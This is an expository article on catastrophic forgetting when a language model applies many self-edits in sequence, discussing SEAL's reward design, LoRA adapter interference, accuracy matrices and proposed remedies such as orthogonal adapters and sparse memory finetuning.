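# Catastrophic forgetting when a language model applies many self-edits in sequence

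## What a self-edit is and how forgetting is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of earlier learning when it trains on something new. A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train the model before release, mostly in pretraining, a long first phase on a vast collection of text. After release the weights stay fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from Transformer, a publication that covers AI, describes a chatbot's apparent memory of its user as only text that the software looks up in a separate database.

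A *self-edit* is text that a language model generates in order to change itself. The model trains on the text and keeps the changed weights, which is one way for it to go on learning. The term comes from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system called SEAL. When a model applies self-edits in sequence, the tenth changes weights that already hold the first nine, and accuracy on the earlier material tends to fall. SEAL trains a model to write good self-edits by rewarding it for what each one teaches. Zweiger and colleagues asked whether the reward should also shrink when an edit damages earlier ones, but left the question to later work.

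### One passage, two loops

Take an invented passage of one sentence: "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 and replaced a ferry that had run since 1804." The model receives it together with a request to list what follows from it, and might produce this:

- Before 1931, people crossed the river at Harrow by ferry.
- The ferry ran for 127 years.
- The Harrow Bridge did not exist in 1900.

The list is the self-edit. It adds no new information, since every line follows from the passage, but it puts the content into forms closer to the questions someone might later ask. That seems to matter, because in the SEAL experiments, training on the passage alone raised accuracy on questions about it only from 32.7% to 33.5%. A self-edit can also include training settings. For a set of abstract visual puzzles, Zweiger and colleagues had the model choose how to vary the example puzzles, how far each training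 step should move the weights, and how many times to go through the data.

The next step is the *inner update*, which applies one self-edit to the weights by fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model, usually on a small amount of text). The training program splits the list at its line breaks so that each line becomes a short document, adds the original passage, and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts these documents better. Zweiger and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, and went through the documents ten times. They then asked the model questions about the passage, such as how people crossed the river in 1900, without showing it the passage. Otherwise the model could copy the answer, and the test would not measure what was stored in the weights. The real passages came from SQuAD, a public collection of passages with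 reference answers and about five questions per passage. A second language model marked each answer right or wrong.

The *outer loop* is the reinforcement learning that trains the model to write better self-edits. In each round, Zweiger and colleagues had the model write five self-edits for each of 50 passages. They ran the inner update for every self-edit three times with different random seeds, for a total of 750 inner updates a round, and averaged the test scores. They kept the self-edit with the best average for each passage, then fine-tuned the model to produce those 50 self-edits when given the matching passages. An inner update stores information about the bridge in the weights, whereas the outer loop discards that information and changes how the model writes about any passage.

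The reward in this scheme covers only one passage, so a self-edit that taught the model everything about the bridge but erased what it had learned from nine other passages would still earn the full reward. The reward also depends on the model's weights at the time of the update, but Zweiger and colleagues note that the model writes the self-edit with only the passage as input, not its own weights. The same list could be a good self-edit for a fresh model and a harmful one for a model already trained on a hundred passages, and the input would not directly show which case applied.

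### Adapters, merging and the choice to keep an edit

SEAL does not adjust all seven billion weights for a few lines of text. It uses a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed for cheap fine-tuning. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices, by which each layer multiplies its input. Call one of them W, with d rows and k columns. A *low-rank adapter* leaves W frozen and adds a product of two thin matrices to it:

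W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The *rank* r is much smaller than d or k. The constant α sets how strongly the adapter acts. Training changes only A and B, and B starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until training begins. In SEAL's inner updates r is 32 and α is 64, so the scaling factor α/r is 2. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank-32 adapter has 256,000 numbers to train, which is 1.6% of the 16 million in W.

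*Merging* means computing W′ once and storing it in place of W. The merged model runs as fast as the original and no longer has a separate adapter. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting the product of B and A from W′ recovers W. This can undo the latest edit if A and B have been kept, but it works less well for older edits. Later adapters were trained on weights that included the older edit, so removing it leaves them applied to a different model from the one they were trained on.

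Whether forgetting can occur at all depends on what the experimenter does after the inner update. She can throw the adapter away and start the next passage from the original weights. If θ₀ stands for those weights, the second edit then gives

θ₂ = fine-tune(θ₀, self-edit 2),

and no edit can damage another, because no two of them ever share a model. Or she can merge the adapter and continue from the result:

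θ₂ = fine-tune(θ₁, self-edit 2).

Edits accumulate only in this second regime, so the question of forgetting arises only there. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this regime throughout. Its system, SCoL, trains a model to choose which of its layers each update may change, and merges each accepted adapter immediately, so the running model is always a single set of weights rather than a stack of adapters.

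SEAL's outer loop, by contrast, resets the model after each self-edit. The model therefore learns to write self-edits that work on their own, and is never rewarded for how they work in a sequence, where forgetting happens. Zweiger and colleagues also report a run in which the model trains on self-edits for 200 passages together, which tests the effect of volume but not of sequence.

### Why new training damages old learning

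A training step computes how the error on the current data changes with each weight (the *gradient*), then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The model uses the same weights for many pieces of knowledge, and the calculation doesn't include the error on old data, so a step that improves performance on the new passage can worsen it on an old one.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, turned this into a condition that one can check. Let g be the gradient of the error on the new data and gₖ the gradient of the error on an earlier task k. A small training step of size η changes the old error by approximately

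−η · ⟨g, gₖ⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite ones. If it is positive, learning the new material improves the old task as well. If it is negative, the old error rises. The approximation holds for small steps around the current weights, and an inner update takes many steps.

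Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, long before modern language models. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work, describes their best-known experiment. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that involve adding one, from 1+1 up to 9+1 and 1+9, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the old sums dropped from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the old sums right.

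French reserves the word "catastrophic" for sudden forgetting, as opposed to the gradual forgetting seen in people. Current work on language models uses the term more loosely. Zweiger and colleagues, for example, apply it to a slow decline over eight edits. There is some reason to expect a slow decline in these models. French cites work from the 1990s in which catastrophic interference disappeared once researchers had pre-trained a network on random samples from a domain with a lot of regular structure, presumably because new examples then resembled what the network already handled. Language has such structure, but self-edits mostly carry facts that don't follow from it, such as the year a particular bridge opened.

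### The accuracy matrix

To measure forgetting, an experimenter has to test the same material more than once. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed doing this systematically and recording the results in a table, the *accuracy matrix*. The entry in row i and column j is the accuracy on task j after the model has gone through edit i. Here is an invented example with three passages, in which each entry is an average over many runs. (With five questions to a passage, a single changed answer in a single run would shift an entry by 0.20.)

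| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After edit 1 | 0.60 | | |
| After edit 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | |
| After edit 3 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

In the first column, the model answers a third of the questions about passage 1 at the start and 60% after the edit that teaches that passage. The second edit lowers this accuracy by ten percentage points, and the third lowers it by six more.

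Three numbers summarize the table. *Immediate accuracy* is the average of the diagonal, where each passage is scored right after its own edit: (0.60 + 0.64 + 0.62) / 3 = 0.62. *Retention*, as Wang and colleagues define it, is the average of the last row without its final entry, which is excluded because no later edit has followed it: (0.44 + 0.52) / 2 = 0.48. The *average drop* is how far the earlier passages fall, on average, from their first scores to their scores in the last row: (0.60 − 0.44) is 0.16 and (0.64 − 0.52) is 0.12, which average to 0.14. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report the same quantity with the opposite sign and call it backward transfer, because later learning can also raise an old score.

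In this example, the average drop equals immediate accuracy minus retention only by coincidence. If the third edit had scored 0.80, immediate accuracy would be 0.68 and the difference would be 0.20, but the first two passages would have lost the same amount as before. Definitions also vary between papers, and even within them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato include the newest task when they average the last row, which would give 0.53 here. Wang and colleagues report "retention" values between 27% and 74% in an appendix table and note that these follow a different definition from the one in their main results.

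None of these numbers is enough alone. A model that learns little has little to forget, so a small drop in accuracy is easy to achieve. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's tests, on 20 versions of a digit-recognition task, giving each task its own small network produced no forgetting but an average accuracy of only 0.56, while their own method, which shares one network across the tasks, reached 0.86. Accuracy can also overstate how much a network has forgotten. French describes experiments in which a network that failed every test on its old material relearned it very quickly, so much of the learning must have survived in the weights, though later work found cases where the old learning had not survived.

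The first row of the table, the accuracy before any edit, is the easiest to leave out, but the other rows mean little without it. The first two edits raised accuracy from 0.33 to an average of 0.62, a gain of 0.29, and the average drop of 0.14 means the model then lost about half of that gain. If the model had started at 0.50 with the same immediate accuracy, retention and average drop, the gain would have been only 0.12, and the model would have finished at 0.48, less accurate on these passages than before any edit. If it had started at 0.05, the same drop would have been about a quarter of the gain.

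A retention score should be compared with the unedited model's score. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, SCoL ended a stream of 100 edits with a retention of 20.46%. This doesn't mean that a fifth of the material was saved, because the unedited model had answered 28.17% of the questions.

A final score below the starting one also points to a different kind of loss, because the unedited model could only have answered those questions from its original training. Besides forgetting an earlier edit, such as the one about the bridge, a model can lose abilities that came from pretraining and get worse at arithmetic, at following instructions, or at recalling facts it knew before any edits. Transformer raises this second danger for any model that keeps updating on what its users tell it, since enough updates, even from people who mean well, would probably erode the initial training.

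The accuracy matrix is poorly suited to detecting damage to what the model could do before the edits. In their test of accumulating edits, Zweiger and colleagues retested only passages that the model had already edited in. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test every task after every stage, including tasks still to come, and doing the same here would fill the empty cells in the upper right of the table. If accuracy on passage 3 fell from 0.33 to 0.25 before the model had trained on it, the first two edits would have damaged knowledge or ability that the model already had. Even the full table covers only questions about the passages in the stream, so arithmetic or instruction-following needs a separate test. With a forgetting penalty computed from the matrix alone, a self-edit that left every earlier passage intact could ruin the model's arithmetic without any reduction in reward.

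## The SEAL experiment: eight self-edits in a row

Zweiger and colleagues at MIT released SEAL in June 2025 and published it at NeurIPS later that year. Most of their experiments apply one self-edit to a fresh model. One experiment applies eight in a row to the same model, and its accuracy on the earlier passages declines as the edits accumulate. The details of SEAL's reward show what would have to change for the model to learn to avoid this forgetting.

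### How SEAL rewards a self-edit

A model with weights θ reads a passage C and writes a self-edit SE, and the inner update changes θ to θ′. The reward, r(SE, τ, θ), is 1 if the model answers τ, a set of questions about the passage, better with θ′ than with θ, and 0 otherwise. For the passage experiments, Zweiger and colleagues used a stricter rule that gave a reward of 1 only to the best of each passage's five self-edits.

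The reward depends on the result of a whole fine-tuning run, and one cannot simply differentiate it with respect to θ. The MIT group therefore treats it as a fixed number attached to each self-edit. For N passages with M self-edits each, the gradient that trains the model is then approximately

−(1/NM) · Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ∇ log p(SEᵢⱼ | Cᵢ),

where p(SEᵢⱼ | Cᵢ) is the probability that the model writes self-edit j when it reads passage i. A self-edit with a reward of 0 drops out of the sum. The terms that remain are those of ordinary fine-tuning on the winning self-edits, which is why the outer loop can use fine-tuning. This procedure goes by the name of ReST-EM and is a form of *filtered behavior cloning*. Zweiger and colleagues had also tried PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, but found the training unstable.

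A score from an older version of the model may not hold for the current one, so each round starts with new self-edits and new scores. Scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, and the 750 inner updates in one round took about six hours on two Nvidia H100 data-center chips. The group ran two rounds.

With a best-of-five reward, a forgetting penalty would matter only when it changed which of the five candidates won. If all five did about the same damage to earlier learning, subtracting the damage wouldn't change the ranking, and the model would learn nothing about retention. The ranking is also noisy because each score averages only about fifteen graded answers (three runs on about five questions), so a small difference in damage might not decide the winner.

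### What one self-edit achieves

The unedited model correctly answered 32.7% of 974 questions about 200 passages that SEAL had not trained on. Self-edits from the model before any reinforcement learning raised this to 39.7%. Accuracy was 43.7% after one round of reinforcement learning and 47.0% after two. Lists of implications from GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, gave 46.3%.

The model learned, in part, to write longer self-edits. Zweiger and colleagues show its self-edits for a passage about Amazonian tribes who map their land with handheld GPS devices. The model wrote two lines before training, five after one round and ten after two. The edited model answered all three test questions correctly with the ten-line version, but only one with either shorter version. Several of the ten lines don't follow from the passage, such as one about illegal gold mining. None of them names the Trio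 Tribe, which was the answer to one of the questions, so the model presumably learned the name from the passage, which SEAL includes in the training text. The group acknowledges that the differences between rounds are often subtler than in this example.

Zweiger and colleagues also tested how much of the gain they could get just by asking for more text. Accuracy reached 49.3% when they asked the untrained model for a "long list" of implications and 49.4% when they asked it to rewrite the passage in several ways, both above SEAL's 47.0% with the standard request. Reinforcement learning improved the results of these better requests too, and two rounds of training on rewrites gave the paper's best result, 55.6%.

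Longer self-edits could make the model forget more of its earlier edits. With one training step per line and ten passes through the text, two lines plus the passage take 30 steps, while ten lines plus the passage take 110. SEAL's reward doesn't penalize the extra steps, even though each one changes weights that may hold earlier edits. A model trained on this reward could therefore forget more than one without that training. Running the same stream of passages with self-edits from both models would test this conjecture.

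SEAL's other results are on the visual puzzles, where a small model (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) solved the test puzzle after 72.5% of its self-edits, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. This test covered only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew could be solved with a good choice of settings. The sequential test used only passages, so it gives no evidence on whether a skill learned from one self-edit survives later ones.

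### Eight passages in sequence

Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a stream of eight passages from the evaluation set. Each passage led to a new self-edit and inner update. After every update, they asked the model about all the passages it had seen so far, so passage 1 was tested eight times and passage 8 once. The results fill the 36 entries in the lower triangle of an accuracy matrix. Their table of standard errors also has a row numbered zero with a value for every passage, which suggests that they tested all eight before the first edit too.

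The SEAL paper shows the accuracies in a figure and reports that accuracy on earlier passages "gradually declines" as the number of edits grows, though the model gets through several updates "without complete collapse." *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, a news article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, also describes the decline as slow. Neither account gives the size of the loss or states whether the model still knew more about the earlier passages at the end than before any edit. It may not have, even without a complete collapse, because a single self-edit adds about 14 percentage points on average, and a passage could lose all of that and still score around a third.

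The standard errors give an idea of how large a loss the test could detect. A standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the value that unlimited testing would give. These are the values in percentage points for three of the times at which the group tested each passage:

| Passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
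| Right after its own edit | 2.7 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| After the eighth edit | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

If the first and last scores for passage 1 are treated as independent, the error on their difference is √(2.7² + 2.4²), or 3.6 points, so a drop of less than about 7 points would be hard to tell from noise. Suppose a passage rose from 33% to 47% with its own edit, then fell to 40% by the end. It would have lost half its gain, but neither the 7-point loss nor the remaining 7-point gain would be clearly distinguishable from noise.

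Under the same assumption, averaging the drop over the seven earlier passages reduces its error to about 1.6 points, so a drop of little more than 3 points would be detectable. The test could therefore show a general decline even if no single passage shows one convincingly. The assumption is probably too pessimistic, because both scores come from the same passages and some of the noise should cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

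In its June 2025 description, the group did not say how many streams it averaged, but the size of the errors is a clue. With five questions per passage and an accuracy near 40%, chance alone gives the score on a randomly drawn passage a standard deviation of about 22 points (√(0.4 × 0.6 / 5)). Getting the standard error down to 3 points would take around fifty streams with different passages, and more if some passages are harder than others. If the group ran the same eight passages repeatedly, fewer runs could give the same errors, but the result would be weaker evidence about other passages.

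It is also unclear from the description whether the group merged each adapter before training the next or kept training a single adapter, though the edits accumulate either way. The group probably merged them, but this isn't certain. The evidence comes from Hoy and Celik (2025), who extended SEAL's released code in *STABLE* with a test that each edit must pass before merging, and who describe SEAL's own adapters as merged one after another.

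### What the reward leaves out

SEAL's reward r(SE, τ, θ) uses questions τ about a single passage, and the starting weights θ have not been updated on any earlier passage. The reward could favor self-edits that preserve knowledge from earlier passages only if θ had already been updated on those passages and τ included questions about them.

Adding questions about seven other passages to τ would achieve little if the experimenter still started from a fresh model. The model would have learned nothing from those passages, so a penalty could only detect forgetting on the roughly one-third of the questions that the model could already answer from pretraining.

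If the experimenter changed only the starting weights, the model would learn to write self-edits that work in an already edited model. This could raise immediate accuracy late in a stream, but it would not train the model to preserve what it learned from earlier passages, because questions about those passages would still not count toward the reward.

To reward retention, the experimenter therefore has to score each candidate self-edit on a model that already holds several edits, with questions about all of them. Testing a candidate on eight passages instead of one takes about forty questions rather than five, but no additional fine-tuning for that candidate. However, she has to build the partly edited models first, and she can't run the updates within one stream in parallel because each depends on the last. A round of independent updates already takes six hours in SEAL, so the extra time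 matters.

In SEAL the same model writes the self-edits and trains on them, so a long stream of inner updates may also damage its ability to write them, an effect the single-edit reward doesn't measure. If immediate accuracy fell toward the end of a stream, the accuracy matrix wouldn't show whether the model had become worse at learning from self-edits or worse at writing them. Zweiger and colleagues mention a variant in which a teacher model writes the self-edits and a student model trains on them. This would separate the two causes, because the student's forgetting wouldn't affect the teacher's writing.

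### Two hundred passages at once

Joint training gives some reason to doubt that the decline occurs because the adapters are too small to hold eight passages. Zweiger and colleagues trained on 200 passages together with the same adapter rank they used for a single passage, 32, and then tested the model on all 974 questions.

| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
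| None (unedited model) | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and self-edits before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and text from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's self-edits | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After training on SEAL's self-edits for 200 passages, the model scored 11 points above its starting level, only about 3 points lower than when it learned each passage alone. If one rank-32 adapter can hold that much, eight passages should not exceed its capacity. The sequential run may even have had more capacity, since the eight changes together could have a rank of up to 256 if the researchers merged a new adapter after each edit.

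The more plausible cause is the order of training. In a joint run, the material for passage 1 is still in the training set when the model learns passage 200. If a step damages what the model learned from passage 1, the training error rises and later steps can correct it. In a sequential run, nothing corrects that damage once training on passage 1 has ended.

This comparison isn't controlled, however. For joint training, the model wrote five self-edits per passage instead of one, so it had more varied text to learn from. The training program also kept each self-edit whole instead of splitting it into lines, went through the data three times instead of ten, and averaged eight documents into each step. A thousand self-edits take about 375 steps under those settings. Eight ten-line self-edits under the single-passage settings would take 880 steps, more than twice as many, for one twenty-fifth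 as many passages. Some of the forgetting in the sequential test might therefore come from training too hard on each passage, and gentler settings might reduce it without changing the reward. A fair test would use the same eight self-edits and the same number of steps to train once in sequence and once with the self-edits mixed together.

The joint results also suggest that the text that teaches one passage best on its own is not always the text that works best when a model learns many passages together. Zweiger and colleagues describe the ranking of the methods as similar in the two columns, and SEAL comes first in both. But GPT-4.1's text led the untrained model's self-edits by 6.6 points with one passage at a time and trailed them by 1.6 points with 200 together. On 974 questions, a gap of 1.6 points could easily be chance, but the loss of a 6.6-point lead is harder to explain that way.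 SEAL's own advantage over the untrained model shrank from 7.3 points to 2.8. The extra self-edits may explain some of these changes, since five mediocre lists could cover a passage about as well as five good ones. Still, the results are a reason to train on sequences of edits, even without a penalty for forgetting.

### Proposed remedies and later studies

Zweiger and colleagues did not try to reduce the forgetting, but they name three ways in which later work might:

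- *Reward shaping* would subtract something from the reward when accuracy on earlier passages falls.
- *Null-space constrained edits* would restrict each weight change to directions that leave the network's response to earlier material almost unchanged.
- *Representational superposition* would store several models in one set of weights and retrieve each with its own key.

Only reward shaping changes what the model learns to write. The other two change how the weights store an edit, so in principle they could protect earlier passages regardless of what the self-edit contains. One practical difficulty with superposition is that a user's question isn't labeled with the edit that holds the answer, so the system would need some way to choose the key.

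Some follow-up work on SEAL has not addressed forgetting. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could design its own kind of self-edit. In SEAL, a person writes the request for a self-edit, such as "list the implications." Cheong's group had the model, Qwen3-8B, write the request too and choose training settings to go with it. In one version, the model also saw a small archive of the best and worst earlier requests with their scores. That version reached a peak accuracy of 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for SEAL's request to rewrite the passage. The model's requests also quickly became less varied, and the archive sometimes sped this up.

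These experiments don't test accumulated edits. Cheong and colleagues ran only one round of self-improvement, to keep the problem tractable, and applied each self-edit to a separate copy of the current model. But the gap in the reward matters more in their setup, because a model that picks its own training settings controls how far each edit moves the weights. The model was rewarded only for accuracy on the new passage, so it had no incentive to protect earlier edits by choosing settings that changed the weights less.

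Two other studies do let edits accumulate. Hoy and Celik ran 12 streams of eight passages each, the same length as SEAL's, for every version of their acceptance test. Wang and colleagues extended the stream to 100 edits and trained SCoL with a reward that accounts for forgetting.

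## Whether low-rank adapters protect earlier edits

Zweiger and colleagues used low-rank adapters throughout, and accuracy on earlier passages still declined. An adapter trains far fewer numbers than the weight matrix contains, but that doesn't ensure that it leaves old knowledge alone. Its rank limits how many directions of input an update responds to, but not how strongly the update responds or whether it responds to the same inputs as an earlier edit.

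### How two merged adapters interfere

In a rank-one adapter, B is a single column and A is a single row. If we ignore the scaling factor, the adapter adds BAx to the layer's output for an input x. The number Ax measures how far x points along A, and the adapter adds that multiple of B.

Suppose a question about the Harrow Bridge reaches the layer as (1, 0), and the model answers correctly if the layer's output shifts by (1, 0). The first edit achieves this with A₁ = (1, 0) and B₁ = (1, 0), where B₁ is a column written as a row. A second edit teaches a fact about another bridge. The question about that bridge reaches the layer as a similar input, (0.8, 0.6), and the correct answer requires a shift of (0, 1). The first edit, which is already in the weights, shifts the output for this input by 0.8 × (1, 0), and the second edit has to cancel that shift. Training therefore arrives at A₂ = (0.8,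 0.6) and B₂ = (−0.8, 1).

The new question now gets exactly the shift it needs. But the Harrow question also points 0.8 of the way along A₂, so its shift becomes

(1, 0) + 0.8 × (−0.8, 1) = (0.36, 0.8).

Only 36% of what the first edit taught remains, and the Harrow question also receives 80% of the shift meant for the other bridge. If the second question had instead reached the layer as (0, 1), at a right angle to the first, both adapters would still have had the lowest possible rank, but the second would have had nothing to cancel. Training would have given A₂ = (0, 1) and B₂ = (0, 1). Since A₂ multiplied by (1, 0) is zero, the Harrow question would have kept its shift of (1, 0).

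*Bilinear Optimization Divergence* (2026) states the general rule that if A gives zero for every old input, so does BA, whatever B contains. When A doesn't give zero, the damage grows with the size of the update. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, analyzed a simplified transformer and found signs that forgetting starts once the update passes a threshold size. Shrinking an adapter before the merge, as Hoy and Celik do with some edits, reduces the damage but also weakens the edit's intended effect. Halving the second adapter in the example would leave the Harrow question at (0.68, 0.4) and bring the new question only to (0.4, 0.5).

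### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Adapters might still cause less forgetting than training all the weights. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by training Llama-2-7B on programming or mathematics, using either full fine-tuning or adapters of rank 16, 64 or 256. Some runs used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, and others used prompts paired with example answers. The researchers measured learning with new problems in the same subject, and forgetting with the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

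After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the programming problems, and the rank-256 adapter solved 22.4%. On the tests of older abilities, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5% and the adapter scored 61.7%. When Biderman and colleagues trained on programming prompts and answers instead, the model learned more with higher-rank adapters. After four passes through the data, it solved 35.8% of the problems at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256, which was about the same as the best result from full fine-tuning. Higher ranks also tended to cause more forgetting, so the group describes rank as a way to trade learning against forgetting.

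In mathematics, the protection almost disappeared. After training on raw text, the model scored 61.6% on the older abilities with the rank-256 adapter and 61.3% with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also learned far more of the new subject. The group concluded that LoRA could offer the better balance between learning and forgetting for code, and full fine-tuning the better balance for mathematics. All of these results measure the loss of pretrained abilities after a single long run. They are relevant to the gradual erosion of the original model, but don't show how much a tenth edit damages the first.

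A model trained with LoRA can forget less than a fully fine-tuned one and still end up less accurate. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test in which BERT, an older and much smaller language model, was trained on several language tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA, but the fully fine-tuned model finished with a higher average accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA.

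### Learning rate and rank

The *learning rate* sets how far each training step moves the weights. Biderman and colleagues trained each method at the rate where it learned best, and *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) argues that this choice produced their result. In its experiments, lowering the rate for full fine-tuning also made the model learn less and forget less, and some fully fine-tuned version of the model always learned more and forgot less than LoRA did. These experiments included GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and used the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as in pretraining.

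Other comparisons at equal learning disagree. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, though it could forget more than full fine-tuning at large learning rates. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-weight model learned about as many new answers with a rank-16 adapter as with full fine-tuning. On medical questions, it then lost 50.4% of its previously correct answers with the adapter and 46.5% with full fine-tuning. The two methods were also close on the other three question sets. This mixed evidence gives little reason to rely on low rank alone to protect earlier edits.

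The learning rate seems to matter more than the rank, at least within the usual range. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, include a table that shows the two effects separately. They taught a model 1,000 facts and scored it from 0 to 1 on those facts and on unrelated questions. These are the results for LoRA with a simple optimizer, SGD:

| Learning rate | Rank | New facts | Unrelated questions |
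|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 128 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 128 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 128 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At a learning rate of 0.2, doubling the rank improved learning and did not visibly change the unrelated score. Raising the learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.2 lowered that score by about a third, and a rate of 2 destroyed the model. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Steele, 2026) also found modest effects of rank. On five language tasks in sequence, forgetting was 8.8 points at rank 4, 11.1 at rank 8 and 10.8 at rank 16. Steele argues that rank matters mainly when tasks are similar. But in his fitted formula, forgetting rises as the tasks' gradients become more separate. This is the opposite of what the bridge example predicts, and he attributes it to differences between the tasks themselves.

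Biderman and colleagues recommend the highest learning rate at which training stays stable. That makes sense for a single run but is probably poor advice for a hundred merged edits, because every unnecessarily large update can damage all the edits before it.

### Writing facts one after another

In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on one fact at a time, each paraphrased many times, and compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and their own new method. They measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions not used in the training. The score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the new method. These are relative losses, so LoRA left the model with less than a third of its original score.

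*Sparse memory fine-tuning* needs a model with a memory layer, a table of one million slots that replaces an ordinary layer in the middle of the model. Each slot holds a list of trainable numbers. For each token, each of four lookup heads reads only 32 slots. For every batch of training text, the program counts how often the model reads each slot and compares the counts with those from 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text. It then updates only the 500 slots most specific to the new fact and freezes everything else. Slots that the model reads for grammar, whatever the topic, therefore tend to stay unchanged.

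The comparison isn't entirely even, because the model with the memory layer started with a higher score and used a different optimizer than the other two. Lin and colleagues report that it still forgot less when all three used the same optimizer. The table doesn't grow as the edits reach the hundreds. A hundred one-step edits change at most 50,000 of its million slots, or 5%, although an inner update in SEAL takes many steps and could change far more.

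The larger drawback is that most existing models have no such table. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to trained models and reports little forgetting. Some newer models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, have a related component that looks up stored numbers for short sequences of words. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits facts by changing only those numbers. On one set of factual edits, EngramEdit lowered the score for unrelated facts from 86.8 to 85.2, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 43.8 and a variant of LoRA lowered it to 51.1. On a second set, EngramEdit lowered this score by 3.3 points, while ordinary fine-tuning slightly raised it.

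Lin and colleagues give a single score for all 1,000 facts at the end, without separating early from late ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested earlier facts directly, using a setup similar to SEAL's sequence of edits. They wrote 20 invented facts into Qwen3-4B, training a new rank-16 adapter for each and merging it into the model before training the next. When the training data repeated the same statement of each fact in two formats, the model could afterwards answer 1% of the questions about the first 19 facts. With 24 varied examples per fact, such as rewordings, questions with answers and consequences, it could answer 46%.

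The group then separated the effect of how the model learns a fact from the effect of what it learns afterwards. They wrote one fact, followed by ten others, and tested the first:

| Training text for the first fact | Ten later facts from repeated statements | Ten later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The text for the later facts made a difference of about 38 points, while the text for the first fact had no clear effect. The later text also mattered under full fine-tuning, so this effect isn't specific to adapters. For SEAL, this means the content of a self-edit can strongly affect how much it damages earlier ones. The result also suggests that longer self-edits don't necessarily cause more forgetting, provided the extra lines add variety.

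A reward that counts forgetting could therefore favor self-edits that cause less of it. The same experiments suggest that SEAL's existing reward may already do this to some extent. O'Neill and colleagues compared 15 combinations of text and training method and measured how often the model could state a new fact but not use it. With combinations that produced more of these failures after one edit, the model tended to retain less after twenty (a rank correlation of −0.68, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Text that teaches one fact in a usable form may therefore do less harm to others, even without a penalty for forgetting. This may not hold among the candidate self-edits for a single passage, which are what SEAL chooses between.

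### Adapters in orthogonal subspaces

The bridge example suggests a remedy: train each new adapter so that it doesn't respond to the inputs of earlier edits. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, proposed a method of this kind, O-LoRA. It freezes all earlier adapters, adds a new one for each task, and adds a penalty to the training loss when the new adapter's directions overlap with the old ones. Applied to the input-side matrices, the penalty is

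λ · Σᵢ ‖AᵢAₜᵀ‖²,

where Aₜ belongs to the new adapter, the sum covers all earlier ones, and λ sets the strength. The squared bars stand for the sum of the squares of all entries, which is zero only if every row of Aₜ is orthogonal to every row of every earlier A.

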